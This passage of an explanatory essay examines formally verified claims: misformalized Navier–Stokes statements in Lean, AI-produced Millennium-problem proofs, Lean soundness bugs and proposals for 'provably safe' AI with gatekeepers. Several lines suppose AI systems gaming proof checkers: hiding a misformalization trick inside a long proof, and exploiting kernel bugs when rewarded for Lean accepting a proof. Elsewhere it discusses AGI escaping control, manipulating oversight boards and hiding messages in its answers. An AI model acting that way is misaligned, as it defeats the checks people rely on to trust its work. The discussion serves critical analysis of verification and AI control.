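The first equation sets the acceleration of each bit of fluid equal to the effects of pressure, friction (ν is the viscosity) and an outside force *f*. The second is the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the speed of a real fluid cannot grow without limit, because the fluid consists of molecules, so the answer concerns the equations and has no immediate practical consequences.

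The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman (2022), asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| | Infinite space | Flow that repeats in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth start has a smooth solution for all time | A | B |
| For some smooth start and smooth force, no smooth solution lasts for all time | C | D |

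In infinite space, a solution must also have bounded energy. C allows an outside force, so it is not the exact opposite of A. If a flow broke down with no force, A would be false and C would be true, since zero is a smooth force. But a breakdown that needs a force proves C without settling A.

### A public statement with two errors

In January 2026, David Budden, an entrepreneur, was claiming to be solving the Navier-Stokes problem in Lean. He had not posted a complete proof, but he had named a public repository, LeanMillenniumPrizeProblems, as the source of his formal statement of the problem. In a Lean forum discussion, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), two members, Tomas Skrivan and Mirek Olšák, found flaws in that statement in under four hours.

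The statement is that either every version of the problem has a smooth solution for all time, or breakdown occurs. Each solution comes with an end time T, and a solution for all time is one with T = ∞. But T is a real number in the file, so it cannot be infinite, and no solution can count as lasting for all time, not even that of a fluid at rest with no force on it. Olšák proved in four short steps that the first half of the statement is false.

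The second error is in the domain, the region of space and time where a solution must satisfy the equations. The repository's author gave the domain a default value, apparently believing that this fixed it. But Lean allows a default to be overridden, so anyone can replace the domain with the empty set. The equations then hold trivially, because there are no points at which they could fail.

Roughly, the file defines a flow as breaking down if its solution ends at some time T and no solution lasts longer. Olšák took an arbitrary solution, emptied its domain and changed its end time to T + 1. Lean accepted the result as a longer solution, so by the file's definition no flow ever breaks down, and both halves of the statement are false. He posted a complete Lean "solution" of the Navier–Stokes problem.

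Olšák also noticed a problem with the statement's form. If its two halves had been exact opposites, as one would expect, it would have been "P or not P", which Lean can prove for any P without determining which half is true.

These are cases of misformalization. Olšák's proofs are valid, but they establish nothing about fluids because the file they rely on was badly written. Skrivan worried that an AI might find such a trick and hide it in a long, respectable-looking proof. Jason Rute, another member, was not concerned about a Millennium problem, because the Lean community would examine any claimed solution closely. He worried more about minor theorems that nobody would examine.

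Skrivan rewrote the four statements and submitted them to a collection that Google DeepMind maintains. The collection's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* now lists all four separately, which avoids the "P or not P" problem. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a more cautious and apparently later description of the repository with the errors, marks the formal statements of two other Millennium problems as incomplete and "not a valid target".

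### OpenAI's theorem and the official wording

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution on 8 September. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof some 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra, a publicly announced model, took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. In the solution, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion. A vortex forms, shrinks and speeds up without limit, while its energy stays finite.

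The Lean files are in a public repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which describes two theorems. For every positive viscosity:

- In infinite space, there are a smooth start and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time.
- In a flow that repeats in every direction, there are a smooth start and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.

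OpenAI identifies these as statements C and D, either of which would answer the official question. Neither settles A or B, and the solution OpenAI describes could not settle them, because a fluid at rest stays at rest if nothing pushes it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* concludes that nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics, because anyone can check a Lean proof by machine. This is true of the steps in the proof, but a person still has to read the definitions to determine whether the formal theorems mean the same as C and D.

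The January errors are examples of what to look for. If OpenAI's definition of a solution for all time had required a real number to equal infinity, no such solution could exist, and the theorems would be true for a trivial reason. More generally, adding an unnecessary requirement on solutions or omitting a condition on the force makes a breakdown theorem easier to prove.

One useful way to test the definitions is to prove a known result from them. For example, a fluid at rest with no force on it should count as a smooth solution for all time. In the January discussion, Eric Wieser recommended adding the known results to the formal statements because trying to prove them would probably expose mistakes.

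OpenAI also gives instructions for using Comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. This prevents a change to the theorem from going unnoticed in a long proof. But the formal statement in the challenge file may itself not match the intended theorem, as a member of the Lean users' forum pointed out (Lean Zulip, 2025).

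OpenAI itself made the comparison with C and D in the repository, and the announcement names no outside reviewer. OpenAI later claimed, in October, to have solved the first part of another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory in physics. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, but they did not need to in order to judge what the Lean theorem states.

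### What mathematicians have concluded

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". His opinion carries weight because he wrote the official description, but he was reacting to the news, not reporting on the Lean definitions. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who has criticised OpenAI's written paper, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A commenter on Computational Complexity thought an error in the statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, but added that somebody had "presumably" checked the statement carefully by then.

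None of this amounts to formal acceptance. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules (2022), mathematicians must generally accept a solution, and it must satisfactorily answer the official description. The institute alone decides whether a solution meets these conditions. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported within about a week that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the result's formal statement matched the real problem. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not released. Neither reservation applies to OpenAI's September theorem, which is a different result with its own files.

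### The written paper and the Lean proof

OpenAI also published a paper with the proof in ordinary mathematical language. According to its repository, the Lean files formalize "the results presented in" that paper, which a reader could easily take to mean that Lean has checked the paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, dispute this. They start with a much simpler theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is a square times a number that is not negative, and the resulting Lean proof compiled. The theorem has a valid proof, but the argument the user submitted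 is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. They show GPT-6 Astra's comparisons of the paper with the code and say that each example took careful checking by hand.

The first mismatch concerns an operation that reverses a derivative. Let *F* be a smooth function of two variables that repeats in both directions and averages zero. Let *N* be the derivative in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1), and let *N*⁻¹*F* be the function with average zero whose derivative in that direction is *F*. The paper claims that

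‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄,

where ‖ ‖ₘ is the largest value that a function or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches. The closest theorem in the Lean files has *m* + 5 instead of *m* + 4. It is a weaker estimate, because it requires control of one more derivative of *F*.

The paper's reasoning seems sound here. If *F* is a sum of waves, a bound on *m* + 4 derivatives means that a wave of frequency *k* has size at most about |*k*|^−(*m*+4). Taking *m* derivatives can multiply this by |*k*|^*m*, and inverting *N* can multiply it by about |*k*|, which leaves |*k*|⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* · *r*⁻³ = 1/*r*² over *r*, which is finite. Four extra derivatives are therefore enough. The Lean proof uses a fifth, which makes the sum easier. This does not affect the final theorem,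 because *F* has derivatives of every order.

The second mismatch occurs in a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The paper and the Lean proof both estimate an effect of pressure far from the centre, but their bounds differ, and neither directly replaces the other. The paper applies a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms to a class of functions for which the theorem is hard to prove. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by converting the problem to a class for which the corresponding fact is easy to prove, but this conversion adds a term to the bound.

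Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. But they argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

That reply is compatible with the criticism. An error in the paper could not affect the formal theorem, which depends only on the Lean proof, but the Lean proof also does not verify any step in the paper that it never uses. A mathematician who needs the four-derivative estimate for other work has to check it independently, because Lean checked only the version with five. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's proof. This is reasonable for the Lean proof but not for the paper, which is what most mathematicians would read.

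Bastounis and colleagues make the broader claim in their abstract that faithful translation into Lean is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. Their result likewise concerns a method that would work for every text. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as Bastounis and colleagues did for two estimates.

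According to Computational Complexity, researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form that others can follow. Buckmaster held back one result until Lean had verified it, but published a paper that he called "AI slop". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, complained in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

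### A flaw in the kernel and a flaw in compiled code

All of this assumes that Lean's proof-checking kernel is sound, which it was not in the summer of 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but three days later a user called kiranandcode traced it to a bug in the kernel.

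The advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2 August 2026) uses the same bug to prove that 0 = 1, from which any statement can be proved.

The bug concerned values made up of several fields. An expression that extracts a field from a value has to name that value's type, but the kernel did not check the name in certain nested definitions. Kumar's code combined the missing check with two different expressions that had the same hash, a short number the kernel used to compare expressions. As a result, the kernel treated a value of one type as a value of another.

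The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0. De Moura submitted a fix on the day of the report, and it was in the next day's test build. To exploit the bug, someone had to run specially written code inside Lean and engineer the collision, so a mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger it by accident. But an AI system that gets a reward whenever Lean accepts a proof would be rewarded for exploiting such a bug. De Moura expects more such cases because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

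In September, Trail of Bits described another way to get a false proof, which it had found while using GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code. This one did not involve the kernel. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. If the requested part starts at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original.

This error can affect proofs because Lean has a command, native_decide, that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as proved. Without that command, it would be an ordinary programming error, like the overflow that Claude's fuzzers found in Lean's runtime. Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to prove that the piece was empty, and native_decide to prove that the same piece contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Trail of Bits then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction in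 a few lines. The error affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the Lean developers corrected it in a test version of 4.34.0.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files use a later test version of Lean 4.34.0, so neither flaw is a reason to doubt that theorem, although an undiscovered flaw could still affect it.

### Axiom lists and independent kernels

Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, which in effect let one treat two statements that imply each other as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat equivalent objects as the same. Reservoir's page accepts a solution to a Millennium problem only if it has no gaps and uses no axioms beyond these three.

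The list of axioms immediately reveals Trail of Bits' trick, because its "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on a fourth axiom. The native_decide command added this axiom, whose name includes the command's own. Such an axiom does not show that a proof is wrong, but it means the reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

The forged Collatz proof, which exploited the July bug, showed no extra axioms because the kernel itself had accepted an invalid step. A second safeguard is to recheck the proof with an independently written kernel, so that a bug in one kernel matters only if the other also accepts the invalid step. Nanoda, one such kernel, also accepted the forged proof. Brossard concluded that an independent recheck was not enough against this flaw.

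Independent kernels still reduce the risk, since a forger has to find an invalid step that all of them accept. They were recently used to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He announced it on 20 November, with 17 million lines of Lean and no traditional paper. A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several checkers had accepted it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

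Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* went further, stating that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. After July, this possibility is less remote than it sounds. The claim also leaves out misformalization. Every sound kernel would correctly accept Olšák's proofs about the broken Navier–Stokes statement.

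## "Provably safe" advanced AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to control advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Unlike a proof in pure mathematics, such a proof needs a model of the physical world, as Mobileye's proof did.

### The "only path" of 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, reason that even a superhuman machine cannot prove a false theorem or do what is impossible. They propose that AI should write each program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. A small checker written by people would examine the proof, and the hardware would run the program only if the proof passed. One checker they cite has 300 lines of code. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one takes little computation, so people could use programs from an AI they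 do not trust.

Hardware of this kind would also control DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the programs it runs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which are too messy to verify. AI would produce this code from what a network has learned.

They write that it would be "provably physically impossible" for such a system to break its rules. But their list of unsolved problems includes a framework for proving properties of hardware and a way to prove that a device detects every physical attack. They also concede that an attacker with enough energy could probably destroy any device. A proof can deal only with a model of a chip, as Cohn pointed out about VIPER.

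The paper's main claim gets weaker between the title and the body. The title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". The abstract calls them the only path that guarantees control, which leaves open the possibility that people could control AGI without a guarantee. The body says the approach is "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk, and the end of the same section says it "may be" the only guaranteed solution. The abstract is also more exact than the title about what the proofs would establish, which is that systems "provably satisfy human-specified requirements".

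The argument for "only" relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that holds in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. If no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a hostile AGI might find that way.

This is correct for a finite machine and a precisely stated property, but a proof may exist without anyone being able to find it. A device with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The device may be safe in all of them even though nobody has proved it. The argument also covers only what happens inside the computer, but the harm would happen outside it.

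### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, present a broader version of the proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense needs three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
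- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

Suppose an AI manages an electricity grid. The world model predicts how the grid responds to each switching command, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year. A command reaches the grid only if the verifier approves it. This arrangement, called a gatekeeper, checks the AI's outputs, so nobody has to understand how the AI chose them.

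Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Level 0 | A middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
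| Safety specification | None | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. An ordinary formal proof, which shows that the probability of failure is zero under the world model, is level 9. A system can combine levels, with a stricter model of its sensors than of the people around it.

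Their definition of "guaranteed safe" is looser than the phrase suggests. It accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which can be an estimate of the risk that becomes reliable only as the computer gets more and more time. Such an estimate may be wrong whenever someone has to use it.

Even a perfect proof at level 9 depends on the world model, and a footnote in the paper shows by how much. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model, the probability that it does so in reality is at least

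(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000 and the AI acts once a second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99% after 100 seconds and 90% after 1,000. After 10,000 seconds, less than three hours, it is 37%. The actual probability may be higher, because an AI can stay safe by luck when its model is wrong. To guarantee 99.9% for a whole year, ε would have to be about one in 30 billion. The proof cannot supply ε, which has to come from measurement or judgment.

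This paper too is more cautious in its body than in its abstract. The abstract says the paper argues for "the necessity of this approach". The discussion says the approach may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees, and the conclusion says it "may be necessary" and belongs in a portfolio with testing and other methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states the aim more precisely, as building systems that are guaranteed to meet their specification or that meet it "with a probability that can be guaranteed", but still puts this under the heading "Guaranteed safety by design".

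### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

Russell is known for a related phrase, "provably beneficial" AI. Dalrymple and colleagues connect it with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical game between a person and a machine. Both players get the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine does best by watching, asking and accepting correction. Someone might then prove that its behaviour in this game benefits the person.

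Such a proof has to assume how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. Suppose a machine starts with a 50% probability that a woman prefers tea to coffee, and assumes that people choose their favourite nine times out of ten. She takes tea, so the machine calculates a 90% probability that she prefers it. But if the coffee had run out, her choice is no evidence of her preference, and the probability should still be 50%. Serving her tea is provably the best choice in the model, but she may want coffee. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data often cannot determine what someone wants, because several sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour.

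### Screening DNA synthesis

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AGI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make its DNA. Under their proposal, DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety".

Their paper can be read as requiring a proof that the DNA itself is harmless, since it says that AI would not make designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Omohundro later said that they had not meant this, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), an essay by a co-author of the 2024 paper. He explained that they assume a list of permitted sequences, drawn up for example by a biosafety board, and that the machine only has to keep to this list.

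That property is easy to state. If *W* is the set of permitted sequences, then

for every request and every sequence *s*, if the machine makes *s*, then *s* ∈ *W*.

Engineers could plausibly prove this about the machine's control software, as the seL4 team did for a much more complicated specification. (A machine that never makes anything also complies, so a buyer would want a second theorem about permitted requests.) For the theorem to prevent an attack, however, a good deal else must be true:

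- Every sequence in *W* has to be harmless, both by itself and in combination with others, since laboratories routinely join short pieces of DNA into longer ones. The board has to get this right for organisms that biologists only partly understand.
- The chemistry has to produce the sequence that the software ordered. The chip must behave as its model describes, and nobody may bypass it by connecting the pumps to another computer.
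- The machine in the laboratory has to be the one the proof describes.
- Nobody may trick, bribe or threaten the board into adding a dangerous sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AGI to be able to manipulate people in these ways.
- Every manufacturer has to install the controls, and machines without them have to go out of use. According to Omohundro, today's machines let anybody make anything.

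The theorem would still be valuable, because it would stop software attacks from opening one route to a weapon. But with a list, the hardest question is which DNA is dangerous, and the board has to decide that because the proof does not settle it.

Dalrymple and colleagues do want a proof to help with that question. In their example, the world model relates molecular structures to disease, and an AI verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said the DNA proposal would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

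Ammann replies that nobody has to simulate a whole body to show that a virus cannot infect people. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the side of safety.

The reply makes the problem much smaller, but it covers less than the example in the 2024 paper. The specification in that example also includes toxic chemicals, and some bacteria cause disease without entering human cells. The check would also need a complete list of surface proteins and a model that never misses a harmful pair. Ammann admits that her wider plan for biological defence, which builds on this check, is beyond current capabilities.

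### Common ground between proponents and critics

Ammann wrote her essay mainly in reply to Hatfield-Dodds and to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). The two sides agree that the guarantees concern a model of the world, that more verified software would be useful, and that operators should monitor a running system for signs that its model is wrong.

They also agree that nobody can verify a large language model by analysing its parameters, which would be far harder than verifying the networks in the verification competitions. Omohundro and Ammann answer that this is unnecessary because the gatekeeper checks only what the AI proposes to do.

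Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but if the guarantee depends on a model, an operator should watch for departures from the model. His remark does count against the name "guaranteed safe AI". A commenter who works on it similarly called the term "a misnomer" for what ought to be one imperfect layer of protection among several.

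### The dispute over world models

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could not get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. One of Dickson's examples, which Ammann quotes, is the Perseverance Mars lander. The guarantee covered the software's internal design, but nobody had proved that the lander would land safely or that a short circuit would not stop the software.

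Ammann answers that a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a battery's temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that limit holds, any conclusion that follows from it is also true, and nobody needs to know the battery's exact temperature at the start. A model that allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation. Omohundro adds that engineers can design new systems to fit models they already trust, as chip designers do, so they do not have to predict arbitrary systems.

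This answers the objection about starting conditions, but an overapproximation can be too loose to be useful. Almost any battery will stay below 5,000 degrees, for example, but that limit does not rule out a fire. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". Mobileye's researchers had faced a similar difficulty with children who might run out from behind parked cars.

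Whether anyone can find limits that are true and tight enough to be useful probably depends on the field. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a research vision paper, cites work in which AI agents learned world models with a measurable error. Measuring that error could help estimate ε, but the error may differ in another environment.

Human psychology is a much harder case. Ammann suggests accepting an AI's solution only with a proof that it is the *only* correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which amounts to one bit. It could not hide a message in its choice of solution. One commenter asked for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe if they receive fewer than *N* bits from the AI, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*.

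Dickson also asks how people would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Ammann points to cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device, but grants that people would still have to trust that no one had tampered with the hardware.

### How far AI will cheapen the work, and for which tasks

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification, and that the help will come too late if only a superintelligent AI can overcome them. Ammann expected less powerful AI to suggest models, look for mistakes in them and generate counterexamples, while people check the results. She noted that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

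By late 2026 AI had written Lean proofs with millions of lines, which supports the optimists about proof. There is less evidence about the earlier steps, and some of it is discouraging, such as the language model's faulty version of Ryanair's refund policy.

The proposals also differ in scope. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend proof to anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". The 2024 paper's examples include household robots and an AI that diagnoses disease. Ammann's essay is narrower. She recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not think it promising for chatbots.

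Hatfield-Dodds says he is frustrated that advocates talk about well-understood, closed fields to argue that the programme is feasible, but about the dangers of near-future AI to argue that it is important. He concedes that different people often make the two arguments. He calls the programme "vaporware", though he attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and says he would love to see a demonstration project. A commenter replied that the label was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects were under way.

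In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds also argued that verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. Omohundro answers that an AI can solve any problem people want solved by taking a formal specification and returning a solution with a proof. This works only for problems that someone can specify formally. Another commenter asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work can be specified this way, and the strength of Omohundro's answer depends on that share.

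### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the idea in practice with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, who was first author on the 2024 paper, and is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, describes the original plan. ARIA wanted to show that the most advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

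The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's first funding call offered £3.5 million for the tools (ARIA, 2024). ARIA also funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect society's values. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

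ARIA intended to give one organisation £18 million for the machine-learning part. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, due on 1 October 2025. Eight weeks after that deadline, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency had decided against investing in specialised AI systems because general ones were improving so fast. ARIA cancelled this part and moved the £18 million to the tools.

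ARIA then changed the applications too, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the agency had hoped developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this hope had proved false. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the thesis that ARIA also made the change because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

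These reasons concern politics and the speed of AI progress. ARIA did not report that anyone had tried to build an adequate world model and failed, so the change is not evidence that the method cannot work. But ARIA never funded the main machine-learning project meant to develop the method.

The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software and other systems, along with proofs about them. A guarantee about AI-written software resembles the one for seL4. It can hold even if the AI that wrote the software is unsafe, and it does not make that AI safe.

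ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, invited teams to build and verify security-critical components and other teams to attack them. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call, *ARIA*, listed awards of £2.5–3.5 million for each team of builders and £2–3 million for a team of attackers. A later version listed rolling applications for builders, with a cut-off on 31 October.

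The main result ARIA highlights on its web page comes from a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA does not claim on the page that any team has delivered a working AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. Under the thesis's narrow definition of success, the programme has until the end of 2027 to produce credible demonstrations on systems that matter.

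## What the cases share and what to ask of a claim

In eight of the nine cases, somebody had proved something. The ninth, provably safe AI, is still a proposal. The table compares what people claimed with what they had proved, and lists the inferences that the proof did not justify. "Failed" means someone found a case where the inference leads to a false conclusion. "Unsupported" means the conclusion may be true, but the proof gives no reason to believe it.

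| Case | Phrase | Property proved | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER processor | "a proof that the chip conforms to it" | Two of the chip's four descriptions agree, if the arithmetic is right | Part to whole, model to running system: unsupported |
| seL4 kernel | "Unhackable kernel" | In listed configurations, the C code does only what its specification allows | Correct to secure: failed (timing leaks) |
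| libcrux library | "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library" | Some modules give the specified results and never abort | Part to whole: failed |
| Mobileye's driving rules | "provably safe" | Two cars that both follow the rules do not collide | Model to running system, correct to safe: unsupported |
| Certified neural networks | "provably robust" | Small changes to a given input do not change its label | Stated to intended property, model to running system: failed |
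| Amazon's chatbot checks | "provably truthful responses" | The translated answer follows from the translated rules | Stated to intended property: failed |
| lean-zip | "proved the code correct" | Decompressing what lean-zip compressed gives back the original | Part to whole: failed |
| Navier–Stokes in Lean | Files that formalize "the results presented in" a paper | A smooth force can make a smooth flow break down, as the files define these terms | Stated to intended property, part to whole: unsupported |
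| Provably safe AI | "the only path to controllable AGI" | Nothing yet | Model to running system, correct to safe: unsupported |

The exaggeration came from different people in different cases. RSRE and Charter made the exaggerated claim about VIPER themselves, and Amazon's marketing and Cryspen's status document also claimed more than the evidence supported. Mobileye and the advocates of provably safe AI overstated their case mainly in headlines and titles, and gave the limits in the text. seL4's developers published their assumptions, but headline writers left them out. With lean-zip, de Moura overstated the proof in his slides, and a blogger overstated the bug in a headline. With certified networks, the mistake is mostly the reader's.

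In most of these cases, a reader could have found a more accurate version of the claim in a paper, the documentation or a list of assumptions. Charter may not have been able to find one for VIPER.

The theorems have been much more reliable than the claims based on them. The relevant theorem remained true after KRACK, Meltdown and the lean-zip crash. The main exceptions are the missing assumption in Mobileye's distance formula, MIPVerify's rounding errors and the bug in Lean's kernel. A reader who checks only whether the proof is valid will therefore miss most of the problems in the table.

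### Questions for a careful reader

1. *What exactly is the property?* The words "formally verified" do not name one, and even a strong property has conditions. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain that CompCert's theorem applies if the compiler succeeds and the C program does nothing that the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem does not promise that the compiler will succeed.

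2. *Which parts does it cover, and which version?* A proof of one version may not cover the next, because even a harmless edit can break it. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that Amazon's engineers have seen code verified with a tool called Dafny stop passing after small, seemingly unrelated changes. Users who know where the verification boundary runs can stay inside it. The developers of a control platform for nuclear plants, described in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), use CompCert but strictly avoid its unproved extensions.

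3. *What does the proof assume about the hardware, the surroundings and the users?* An assumption can fail without any warning. CompCert assumes that a program's requests for memory always succeed. In theory, an optimisation could rely on this and delete a programmer's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does. Assumptions can also become false later, for example when a vendor changes a service that the program uses. Wayne concludes in Computer Things that verification can't be a one-off job.

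4. *Who checked that the specification says what its authors meant?* No proof assistant can do this, so it is worth asking for names, preferably of outsiders who know the subject. They can also test a specification. CompCert's theorem depends on a mathematical definition of C, and Campbell, in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, built an equivalent that runs, so that people can try it on test programs.

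5. *What checked the proof, and can an outsider run the check again?* Checkers have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, although they think people are very unlikely to prove something false by stumbling on one. A more ordinary danger is a proof that nobody ran, like those that libcrux's build skipped. An outsider who reruns every proof and lists what it assumes can find such gaps.

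6. *What evidence is there for the rest?* Most of the bugs in libcrux and both of those in lean-zip's tests were in parts without proofs. Tests are especially useful near the boundary, where Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified systems but none in the verified protocols.

### 49,280 proof obligations

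*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) makes a claim to which these questions can be applied. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, supervised AI agents as they wrote and verified a collection of security software. The collection includes encryption, post-quantum methods such as ML-KEM, several network protocols and a messaging client. The agents used SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada suited to formal proof, and a verifier called GNATprove. The abstract reports that GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations.

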